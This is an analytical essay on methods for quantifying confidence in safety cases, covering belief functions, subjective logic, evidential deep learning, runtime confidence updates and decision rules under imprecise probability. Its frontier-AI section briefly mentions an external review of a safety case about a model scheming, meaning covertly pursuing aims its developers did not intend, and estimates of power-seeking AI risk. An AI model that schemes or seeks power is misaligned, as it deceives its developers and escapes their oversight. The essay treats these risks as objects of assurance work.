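The sufficiency would still be 0.765 if the worthless proof left its mass uncommitted instead of counting against the claim. Ayoub and colleagues set no pass mark. They rejected one argument because its uncommitted mass was very high relative to its belief, but here the uncommitted mass is only 0.096, so the damaged safety case would presumably pass. It would also pass if the proof were sound but service records showed overdoses far above the stated limit, since the average would then be 0.777.

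The calculated confidence also depends on how the analyst divides up the hazards. Merging nineteen of them into one changes neither the pump nor the evidence, so it should hardly affect confidence. The 2016 report says that the merger reduces the damaged case from 0.765 to 0.079, which would turn a pass into a clear failure. The 0.079 seems to be an arithmetical slip. Three claims remain after the merger, and their sufficiencies total 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815 = 1.665. Dividing by 21 gives 0.079, but with equal weights the divisor should be 3, which gives 0.555. Insufficiency is then 0.370 and the uncommitted mass 0.075, so the merged case would not fail for excessive uncertainty either.

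The example still has some force, because a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is large for a change of labels. Equal weights cause the fall. If the merged hazard carried nineteen times the weight of each of the others, the average would stay at 0.765. Weights based on each hazard's share of the risk would therefore remove the problem, but Graydon and Holloway found no guidance on choosing weights in any of the papers, and every published argument over hazards used equal weights.

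### Twenty ordinary doubts

When all premises are necessary, Cyra and Górski multiply the confidence in each, so one poorly supported premise is enough to leave little confidence in the conclusion. Enough ordinary doubts have the same effect, which is a weakness of the method. Graydon and Holloway tried it on a system with twenty hazards. They were sure that four were adequately mitigated, had "very high confidence" about thirteen and "high confidence" about three. Cyra and Górski's software rated the system acceptable only "with very low confidence". It gave the same rating when nineteen hazards were certain to be mitigated and the claim about the last had almost no support.

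The same thing happens with plain numbers. Twenty claims at 0.95 multiply to 0.36, and so do nineteen certain claims and one at 0.36. Graydon and Holloway find it implausible that such different cases should look alike, but 0.36 is exactly right if the doubts are independent. In the first case, one of the twenty hazards would be unhandled on average, and the chance that all twenty are handled is 36%.

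It is wrong if the doubts share a cause. Suppose all twenty claims rest on proofs from one theorem prover, and the only doubt is whether the prover works. Then the proofs are all sound or all worthless, and confidence in the whole set is 0.95. In a mixed case, the prover is sound with probability 0.96 and each proof is correct with probability 0.95/0.96 if it is. The result is 0.96 × (0.95/0.96)²⁰, or about 0.78. If nothing is known about how the doubts are related, probability theory gives only the bounds

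$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i(1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\;P(\text{all claims true})\;\le\;\min_i p_i,$$

where pᵢ is the probability of claim i. For twenty claims at 0.95 the bounds are 0 and 0.95. Judging the hazards one by one therefore says almost nothing about all of them together until somebody also judges what the doubts have in common.

The upper bound, the minimum, is also a possible formula, and the qualitative version of Idmessaoud and colleagues' method uses it. The three formulas give the following confidence in the claim that all hazards are handled:

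| Pump with many hazards | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 hazards, all proofs sound | 0.801 | 0.009 | 0.80 |
| 21 hazards, one proof worthless | 0.765 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| The same, with nineteen hazards merged | 0.555 | 0.033 | 0.05 |

Only the minimum both clearly separates the sound case from the damaged one and is unaffected by the merger. But it is the most optimistic figure the individual judgements allow. I would not want to approve a pump based on any one of these columns alone, but an average of 0.765 printed next to a minimum of 0.05 would be hard to misread.

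Nešić and colleagues designed a method to withstand the study's counterexamples. They define what it means for a claim to be true and for evidence to support it, then use a Bayesian network to calculate a lower limit for belief in the top claim. A conclusion in the network holds only if all its premises and the inference rule hold. A case with two hazards scores 0.81, and one with twenty scores 0.56. If evidence for one hazard is missing, the scores drop to 0.08 and 0.057, so the division of hazards makes little difference when evidence is missing.

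The method passes these tests because it multiplies confidence values. The fall from 0.81 to 0.56 is what you would get if each of the eighteen extra hazards added two independent doubts of 1%. It also helps that Nešić and colleagues translate "very high" confidence as 0.99 and "high" as 0.9. When thirteen of the added hazards have only high confidence, the top figure falls to 0.19. They conclude that the pass mark has to depend on the complexity of the system, the company and the stage of development. That seems unavoidable with this formula, but it means 0.56 may be a good score for one system and a bad one for another.

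### A proof against a failed test

The third example comes from the subjective-logic method of Duan and colleagues. Graydon and Holloway found an error in the published numbers, and Duan and colleagues confirmed it. In the example, an airport X-ray scanner must not expose passengers to too much radiation. One branch of the argument is that the software works as intended, and the other is that a timer interlock, which limits the exposure, works correctly. Graydon and Holloway suppose that a thorough proof supports the software claim with masses of (0.95, 0, 0.05), while a failed test contradicts it with (0, 0.95, 0.05). Fusing the two gives the software claim a belief of 0.49 and a disbelief of 0.49. Yet this conflict lowers belief in the top claim, that all causes of excess radiation have been eliminated, only from 0.94 to 0.90.

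The top figure, 0.90, stays high because the method joins the branches with "or" and belief in the interlock claim is 0.81. That figure is not absurd if the interlock alone can prevent a radiation overdose, but if both branches have to hold, a plain product gives 0.40. The fault in that step is using "or" for a claim about *all* causes. Herd and colleagues' distinction between alternative barriers and joint requirements is meant to prevent this mistake.

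The equal values of 0.49 for belief and disbelief are the more serious problem. The proof concerns the source code, but the test ran a compiled program. A wrong compiler setting could make the program dangerous even if the proof is sound, and no further study of the source code would reveal it. Yet when Graydon and Holloway add a source-code inspection with a belief of only 0.6, belief in the software claim rises to 0.51 and exceeds disbelief. Normal safety practice is to find out why the test failed, and they worry that an acceptable top-level figure might become an excuse not to investigate.

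A defender of belief functions has a fairly good answer, because the theory already measures disagreement. Dempster's rule gives the same 0.49 and 0.49 on these inputs, but it first calculates a conflict of 0.90. In the pump case with bad service records, the conflict is 0.74. Rescaling then removes the conflict from the result in both cases, but an assessor could record it at every step and stop the calculation above some level, such as 0.5. Yager's rule would show the problem without a separate record, since it leaves 0.905 of the mass on the software claim uncommitted.

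This answer covers only part of the study. Conflict arises when two bodies of evidence bear on one claim, but the hazard with the worthless proof had only one body of evidence. Averaging across hazards involves no conflict either, so the assessor would also need to look at the weakest claims or use a formula that responds to them. These additions are sensible and the theory allows them, but they mean that the single confidence figure for the top claim is no longer enough for a decision.

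### Settling the objections first

Graydon and Holloway conclude that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system, though they do not claim that the underlying theories are wrong. *Assurance 2.0*, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach to building and judging safety cases, promises to address this concern. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives this as an important reason for choosing the approach.

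Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, calculate confidence only after reviewers have checked that every conclusion follows logically from its premises and have searched for *defeaters*, which are doubts or objections that would undermine the argument. Reviewers must resolve each defeater or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. The worthless proof and the failed test would halt the assessment before confidence was calculated.

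For the arguments that survive, ordinary probability is enough. As in Cyra and Górski's method, the formula depends on the type of step. When diverse pieces of evidence independently support a claim, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the doubts. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by their confidence in a *sideclaim*, which in this case is that the two pieces of evidence are adequate and independent. If that confidence is 90%, the result is 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% that testing alone seemed to give. If independence is in doubt, the higher of the two original figures is a safe lower limit. For a chain of steps that each depend on the last, such as noticing a fault, diagnosing it and withdrawing the pump, they multiply conditional confidences. They used to multiply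 at every step of an argument, but no longer recommend this because confidence in the top claim always came out very low.

One objection is that belief-function methods try to assess three things at once: whether the argument is logically sound, whether it survives objections, and how strong it is. Evidence for and against a claim goes into one calculation, so the result may be high even though nobody has dealt with the evidence against the claim. This criticism fits the X-ray example well.

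The arithmetic differs less than one might expect. Their formula for diverse evidence gives the same result as Dempster's rule when neither source has any mass against the claim. For separate hazards they use a weighted average, as Ayoub and colleagues do. They admit that in their formulas, as in most others, one weak claim among many has little effect on the result. The earlier review protects them from the first counterexample, and a team using belief functions could carry out the same review.

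Their weighted average is also valid only for some kinds of claim. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidence in the three parts is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is a correct probability of safety if exactly one of these situations will arise and the weights are their probabilities. The probability that all three parts of the claim are true is different and could be as low as 65%.

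In Bloomfield and Rushby's version of the example about dividing hazards, two claims with confidences of 95% and 50% average 72.5%, and splitting the first into ten claims at 95% raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and reply that a real argument divides naturally, and that a tenth of a test campaign would deserve less confidence than the whole. That is true of a test campaign but less convincing for hazards, because a separate proof for each of ten hazards can be as strong as one proof for all of them. Their weighting by risk is the better reply, since the ten parts would share the weight of the original claim.

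Even after a thorough review, belief functions have the advantage of distinguishing contrary evidence from missing evidence, which a single probability doesn't do. Bloomfield and Rushby would answer that reviewers have dealt with the contrary evidence by then. How far that is true depends on how the reviewers turn graded evidence into a verdict of true or not true for every claim. They will not pass a claim at 0.05, but whether they pass one at 0.7 is a matter of judgement.

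### Effort, and the tests still missing

Practitioners may be reluctant to use even a sound method. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) cites a survey in which practitioners named the extra work as a key barrier to using methods for assessing confidence. The survey's 19 interviewees mostly relied on peer review, checklists and searching for objections. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about quantitative ones. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mentions a single respondent who thought well of quantitative methods. That respondent had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully supply the probabilities.

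Diemert and Weber estimate the work by counting decisions. Their model argument has 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, close to the average of six published cases. They assume that one step in five needs a full set of parameters and that software defaults simplify the rest. Each rating decision about evidence takes five minutes and each decision about a step 30 seconds:

| Method | Decisions | Hours | Hours if every step needs full parameters |
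|---|---|---|---|
| Belief functions (Idmessaoud and colleagues) | 735 | 26 | 34 |
| Bayesian network (Hobbs and Lloyd) | 480 | 14 | 18 |
| Certus (Diemert and Weber) | 390 | 13 | 270 |

In Certus, Diemert and Weber's own method, users describe belief in words and can write rules for combining it. Diemert also works for a company that sells safety-case software, as the paper discloses. Diemert and Weber base the minutes on what they call intuition and describe the results as rough illustrations.

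Most of the gap between the first two methods comes from assuming that an expert needs five minutes for each rating. In the belief-function method, the expert gives both a decision and a confidence rating for each item of evidence, so rating the evidence takes 22 hours, compared with 11 for the Bayesian network. But an expert who has just read a test report can probably give both ratings together. If the pair takes five minutes, the total drops from 26 hours to about 15. Either way, two to four working days is not much for a system that could kill someone, though Graydon and Holloway note that a full argument might have thousands of steps and items of evidence.

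They are more concerned about where the numbers come from. They found no trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Few of the papers explain how to use the final figure to make a decision. Without a decision rule, a reader can't tell whether a confidence of 0.8 is enough to put a system into service.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests. The first is repeatability, meaning that different people who apply a method to the same argument should get similar results. Cyra and Górski had tested only whether students repeated their own judgements of single steps, so their study does not show how much two assessors would differ on a whole safety case. Repeatability is only a minimum requirement, since a method that always gives medium confidence would pass.

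The second test is whether a method gives similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system. The recalculated hazard example by Nešić and colleagues is a limited version of this test, since it varies only one invented argument. A proper test would have several teams each write a safety case for the same pump, then compare the results.

The third test is whether calculated confidence predicts accidents and incidents. Systems with higher calculated confidence should have fewer of them, and if they don't, the method isn't measuring confidence. Neither Nešić and colleagues nor Bloomfield and Rushby attempt this test, which would be hard because accidents are rare and safety cases are usually confidential. A regulator with a large archive could start by having assessors score old safety cases without knowing which systems later failed.

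## Machine learning, frontier AI and risks without precedent

A regulator's archive of old safety cases would hold little about machine learning. Engineers can check conventional software against a specification, but they can't specify what every air bubble looks like to a sensor. Confidence in a neural network therefore rests mostly on how it performed on a sample of data, and in use it may receive inputs that the sample did not cover. If the network produced an uncommitted mass along with each answer, the rest of the system could respond to it, for instance by stopping the pump.

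### Uncertainty from inside the network

Thierry Denœux built a classifier of this kind in 1995. It treats each stored example near a new input as evidence for that example's class, gives less weight to examples farther away, and combines the evidence by Dempster's rule. Two close neighbours with masses of 0.6 and 0.5 for "bubble" give a belief of 0.8, while two distant ones with 0.05 each give about 0.1 and leave the rest uncommitted. Denœux showed in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) that logistic regression and most neural-network classifiers can also be read as combining evidence by Dempster's rule, a result summarised in *From Shallow to Deep Interactions Between Knowledge Representation, Reasoning and Machine Learning* (2019).

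A more popular approach, evidential deep learning, trains the network to output the amount of evidence directly. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the usual probabilities with a non-negative number e for each of K classes. Belief in class k and the uncertainty are then

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u=\frac{K}{S}, \qquad S=K+\sum_{k}e_k.$$

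For a bubble detector with two classes, evidence of 7 for "bubble" and 1 for "no bubble" gives a belief of 0.7 in "bubble", a belief of 0.1 in "no bubble" and an uncertainty of 0.2. Seven favourable results and one unfavourable one give the same values in subjective logic. In a ten-class example from the paper, a belief of 0.8 in one class and an uncertainty of 0.2 correspond to 40 units of evidence. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises misleading evidence, so that the network's output moves towards total uncertainty on examples it can't classify.

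The first results looked good. When Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated a handwritten 1, a standard network classified it as a 2 and then as a 5, assigning high probability to each wrong answer. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply once the digit had turned about 50 degrees.

But the 7 here is whatever training taught the network to output, not a count of results as in subjective logic. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point out that training data contain correct labels but no correct amounts of uncertainty. For a coin of unknown bias, they show that a learner that only minimises its average loss ends up completely certain that the bias equals the observed share of heads, whether it has seen ten tosses or ten million.

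The penalty for misleading evidence prevents this collapse but creates a different problem, which Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, analyse. In a common version of the method, a penalty with weight λ pulls the output towards ignorance. Shen and colleagues prove that training then drives the network towards a fixed target in which the evidence for all classes adds up to 1/λ. The target uncertainty is therefore

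$$u=\frac{K}{K+1/\lambda}.$$

With ten classes, this is 0.5 if the developer sets λ to 0.1, and 0.09 if they set it to 0.01. The formula does not include the number of training examples. Sensoy and colleagues' original squared-error loss also has a fixed target, but the expression for it is less simple. In experiments with training sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with the amount of data while the uncertainty stayed almost constant.

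Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks work as detectors of unusual inputs, since total evidence tends to be high on familiar data and low elsewhere. This explains the good result on the rotated digit, which required only ranking inputs by total evidence. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that the uncertainty values can be useful relative to one another but do not measure lack of knowledge on an absolute scale. One remedy is to train several networks on random subsets of the data and teach a final network to reproduce their disagreement. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this was among the best methods and its uncertainty did shrink with more data, but training all those networks takes more computation.

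Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined the method without removing the objection. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) identifies a further fault, which is that a network cannot learn from examples to which it assigns no evidence, even though it most needs to learn from those. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, give the method a Bayesian foundation but accept that its uncertainty does not fall to zero even with unlimited data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method as a heuristic that gives a reasonable proxy for uncertainty in practice.

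Belief masses have other uses in work on large models. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies them to models that handle both images and text. *InfoGatherer* (2026) uses masses drawn from documents and a user's answers to help a system decide what to ask next.

An engineer shouldn't copy a network's uncertainty of 0.09 into a safety case as uncommitted mass, because a different training setting would have produced a different figure. The same output may still make a good alarm for unusual inputs, and engineers can test its detection rate as they would for any other alarm.

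### Confidence that changes in operation

Evidence from a system's operation after release can also change confidence in its safety case. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe a method for this, developed at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Their example is a driving function that detects traffic cones at roadworks. On test data the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. Counting these as evidence for and against the claim about the detector's performance gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001.

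The uncertainty is tiny only if the test cones resemble those on the road, so Herd and Heinemann use their judgement to add some more for doubts about the data. Herd and Simon Burton had used subjective logic in 2024 to work out how much such metrics contribute to safety. As with the pump's bench runs, the 0.956 is still an estimate of the chance of detecting a cone, not of confidence that the detector is good enough.

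In operation, a monitor checks each video frame and records a violation if the detector has missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Every ten frames, the monitor turns its counts into an opinion. Three violations give (0.583, 0.25, 0.167). The update first uses cumulative fusion to add the new counts to the old ones. A *refuting challenger* then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that the detector violated its limit, leaving uncertainty unchanged.

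The second step causes most of the drop in belief. With the original test counts and no added uncertainty, fusion alone would lower belief from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. If the challenger then moves a quarter of the belief, 0.716 remains. Getting back to 0.95 would take about 11,500 frames without a violation. Herd and Heinemann chose this asymmetry deliberately, since a violation may call for immediate action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety.

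However, they do not discuss how the rule behaves over long use. Any steady rate of violations eventually drives belief in the claim towards zero, even if the detector gets no worse. Suppose one frame in every thousand violates the limit, at regular intervals. Each violation turns a twelfth of the favourable evidence gathered so far into contrary evidence. The favourable evidence levels off at the equivalent of about 11,000 frames, while the contrary evidence keeps growing, so after a million frames belief in the claim is about 0.01. The belief figure would therefore need a rule for discounting old evidence, which Herd and Heinemann suggest for indicators that are rarely updated.

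They tested the method in a driving simulator. Belief fell in a scenario with violations and rose in one without, and a short night-time drive left some uncertainty. This shows that the update behaves as designed, but not that its figures predict danger. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, which a car on the road would have to get from another sensor or from people labelling the recordings. The method also treats successive windows as independent, although ten frames of badly lit cones are likely to be followed by ten more. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai's 2024 alternative updates ordinary probabilities from operational counts. It has no immediate penalty, but its figures are easy to interpret.

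The challenger comes from the Munich group's 2025 work on objections to claims, which also introduced a "skeptical" version. With both, an analyst can treat evidence against a claim differently from a reason to doubt the evidence for it. In Graydon and Holloway's example, the failed test is contrary evidence and the worthless proof is a reason for doubt. Operators like those of Herd and colleagues could then propagate the updated opinion up the argument tree.

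### Frontier AI safety cases

Unlike the cone detector, frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) have no single task and no measurable error rate, and no engineering standard yet specifies how much assurance they need. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines an argument that a model cannot add unacceptable cyber risk. The argument's two main branches are that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

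The paper follows Bloomfield and Rushby's approach and uses ordinary probability. In a fragment with seven necessary parts, 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each part. Multiplying the confidences gives 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952, and adding the doubts gives nearly the same result, with a total doubt of 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%. Such confidence would be very hard to justify for judgements about future events, and a full safety case has many more than seven parts. Separate arguments for the same claim might make the target easier to reach.

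The paper proposes obtaining the probabilities through a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates, with language models in place of the experts. Other people can then repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning. This helps with Graydon and Holloway's first test, repeatability, but a panel of similar models could repeat the same mistake.

A review of a real frontier safety case had less success with numbers. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the exercise forced a useful examination of the evidence, but its outputs were "not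 directly useful".

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published frontier AI safety case that uses belief functions. A simple calculation shows what they would change. Suppose seven necessary and independent claims each have a belief of 0.9, a disbelief of 0.02 and an uncommitted mass of 0.08. The claim that all seven hold then has

$$Bel=0.9^7\approx 0.48, \qquad Pl=(1-0.02)^7\approx 0.87.$$

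An assessor who had to give a single probability might split the uncommitted mass evenly and put each claim at 0.94, which gives 0.65 for all the claims together. Another developer might have tested its model thoroughly and arrived at a belief of 0.94 and a disbelief of 0.06 for each claim, leaving no mass uncommitted. The single probability would again be 0.65, but the first developer mainly needs more evidence, while the second has to address evidence that its claims are false. Belief functions distinguish the two cases by giving a range of 0.48 to 0.87 for the first developer and a single value of 0.65 for the second.

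Belief functions do not make the target easier to reach. A belief of 0.95 in the whole case still requires a belief of 0.993 in each claim. For the first developer, settling every open question in the model's favour would raise belief only to 0.87, so to reach 0.95 the developer would also have to answer or outweigh the contrary evidence. Belief, the lower end of the range, also depends heavily on the claims being independent. If the seven claims may share causes of error, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's full abilities, the belief could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9, while the plausibility could only range from 0.86 to 0.98.

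The interval also does not determine whether to deploy the model. A regulator who demands a belief of 0.95 would refuse. One who compares a single expected benefit with a single expected harm must first choose a probability between 0.48 and 0.87, and the evidence does not determine which.

### When there is no record

For some risks, even the inputs to such a calculation are guesses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems by how far anyone can check claims about them. Some existing systems can be tested fully, and others only in part. Licensing authorities also routinely deal with unbuilt designs, because they know similar ones. The hardest case is a system with no predecessors and no mature theory. The paper's example is an AI far more capable than humans, for which the evidence consists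 of analogies, comparable historical transitions and theoretical arguments.

People assign probabilities to such risks anyway. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of existential catastrophe from AI follow no standard method. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the argument into premises and gives each a probability that he calls "unstable" and "subjective". In May 2022, he added that his estimates had shifted and he now put the overall risk above 10%. He also warns that the result may depend on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability.

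*Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) cites three defenders of imprecise probability, Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce, for the view that rational degrees of belief need not be single numbers. In Joyce's words, beliefs "should not be any more definitive or unambiguous than the evidence we have". He represents a person's opinions by a family of probability functions and attributes to the person only those opinions on which the whole family agrees. A belief function, read as a set of lower bounds on probabilities, describes one kind of family.

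Nobody seems to have published an estimate of catastrophic AI risk using belief functions, but climate science offers a precedent. *Hierarchical fusion of expert opinion in the Transferable Belief Model* (Ha-Duong, 2008) reanalysed a 1995 survey of 16 experts on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The experts shared much of their evidence, so treating them as independent would have overstated what they knew. Some also contradicted each other completely, which leaves no agreement for Dempster's rule to rescale. A plain average would have weighted each theory by how many of the experts held it, but a theory isn't more likely to be true because more of the people surveyed hold it.

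Ha-Duong grouped the experts into schools of thought. Within each school, he used Denœux's *cautious* rule, which keeps the stronger of two overlapping pieces of evidence so that shared data count once. Between schools, he assumed only that at least one was right, and assigned each product of masses to the union of the two answers. Comparing his results with the later literature suggests that a climate sensitivity below 1.5°C had become less plausible since 1995, while one above 4.5°C remained plausible.

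The method could also be applied to AI risk, where researchers likewise fall into schools, but it may give no information on a yes-or-no question. Suppose one school puts 0.5 on catastrophe, another puts 0.9 on safety, and each leaves the rest uncommitted. The union of "catastrophe" and "safety" is the whole frame, so combining the two views leaves all the mass uncommitted. Climate sensitivity has many possible values, so a union of two views can still exclude some of them. A question about AI would need similarly detailed outcomes, and someone would still have to decide who counts as a school.

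Some evidence suggests that asking experts for single numbers loses information. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists’ uncertainty about climate change?* used a choice experiment to examine what experts know about climate sensitivity, and found that standard surveys may understate their uncertainty. This supports asking for ranges, but it doesn't show what a decision-maker should do with a wide one.

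### Choosing an action

Suppose the evidence about a new AI system puts a mass of 0.001 on catastrophe and 0.6 on safety, and leaves 0.399 uncommitted. Read as bounds, these figures put the probability of catastrophe between 0.001 and 0.4. Assume that safe deployment brings a benefit of 1, and that holding the system back brings 0. The largest loss from a catastrophe at which deployment still pays depends on the decision rule:

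| Rule | Probability of catastrophe used | Deploy if the loss is below |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 0.001 | 999 |
| Equal split, "safe" divided into two outcomes | 0.134 | 6.5 |
| Equal split, "safe" as one outcome | 0.2005 | 4.0 |
| Worst case | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Smets recommended treating masses as beliefs and converting them into probabilities only when a decision is due, by dividing each mass equally among the outcomes it covers. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 5, this rule rejects deployment when "safe" is one outcome but accepts it when someone divides "safe" into "safe and profitable" and "safe but unprofitable". Avoiding this dependence on wording was one of the main reasons for using belief functions, but Smets's rule brings it back at the decision, where it does the most damage.

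The worst-case rule doesn't depend on how one lists the safe outcomes. Its weakness is that it treats ignorance as danger. When all the mass is uncommitted, it treats catastrophe as certain and rejects any system that could conceivably cause one. If holding the system back could also lead to disaster, for example by letting a less careful competitor go first, the rule may reject that too. Levi's rule permits any action that is best under at least one probability in the range. With a loss of 5, deployment is better when the probability of catastrophe is below one in six and holding back is better when it is above, so Levi's rule allows both. This reflects the lack of evidence but leaves the decision-maker to choose between them.

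Bayesians object, as Adam Elga did in 2010, that refusing to settle on one probability can make a person pass up a certain gain. Suppose there are two bets on the same system. The first wins 6 if there is no catastrophe and loses 10 if there is one. The second wins 11 if there is a catastrophe and loses 5 if there is not. Together they gain 1 whatever happens. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to each bet separately rejects both, because the first has an expected loss of 0.4 if the probability of catastrophe is 0.4, and the second has an expected loss of nearly 5 if it is 0.001. Anyone with a single probability would accept at least one of them.

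The usual reply is that a sensible person who knows about both bets will judge them together and accept both. This works when all the choices are known in advance, but it is less convincing when they arrive one at a time, because whether to accept the second bet then depends on whether the person accepted the first. Still, giving up a sure gain of 1 in a contrived sequence of bets seems a smaller fault than risking a great deal on a probability that nobody can support.

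*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a more practical case for using probabilities. When decision-makers have to choose, they often have only imprecise and contested figures from expert judgement to work with. This is true, but it doesn't favour a single figure over a range. A Bayesian who settles on 0.05 and another who settles on 0.2 would decide differently about a loss of 10, and neither could point to evidence for the difference. A range at least makes the disagreement visible, though using one also means departing from the standard method of maximising expected benefit, as Ha-Duong notes.

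Sometimes it is better to add another option, and Barrett and colleagues recommend gradual deployment and other decisions that increase understanding. Suppose a small trial gains 0.2 if the system is safe and loses only 0.2 if it is unsafe, because its operators can shut it down in time. The expected gain is positive for every probability from 0.001 to 0.4 that the system is unsafe, so the trial is better than holding back even under the worst-case rule. But this depends on the operators noticing the danger and surviving it. The argument about superhuman AI that Barrett and colleagues analyse is incompatible with this condition, because one of its premises is that the first lethal failure is final.
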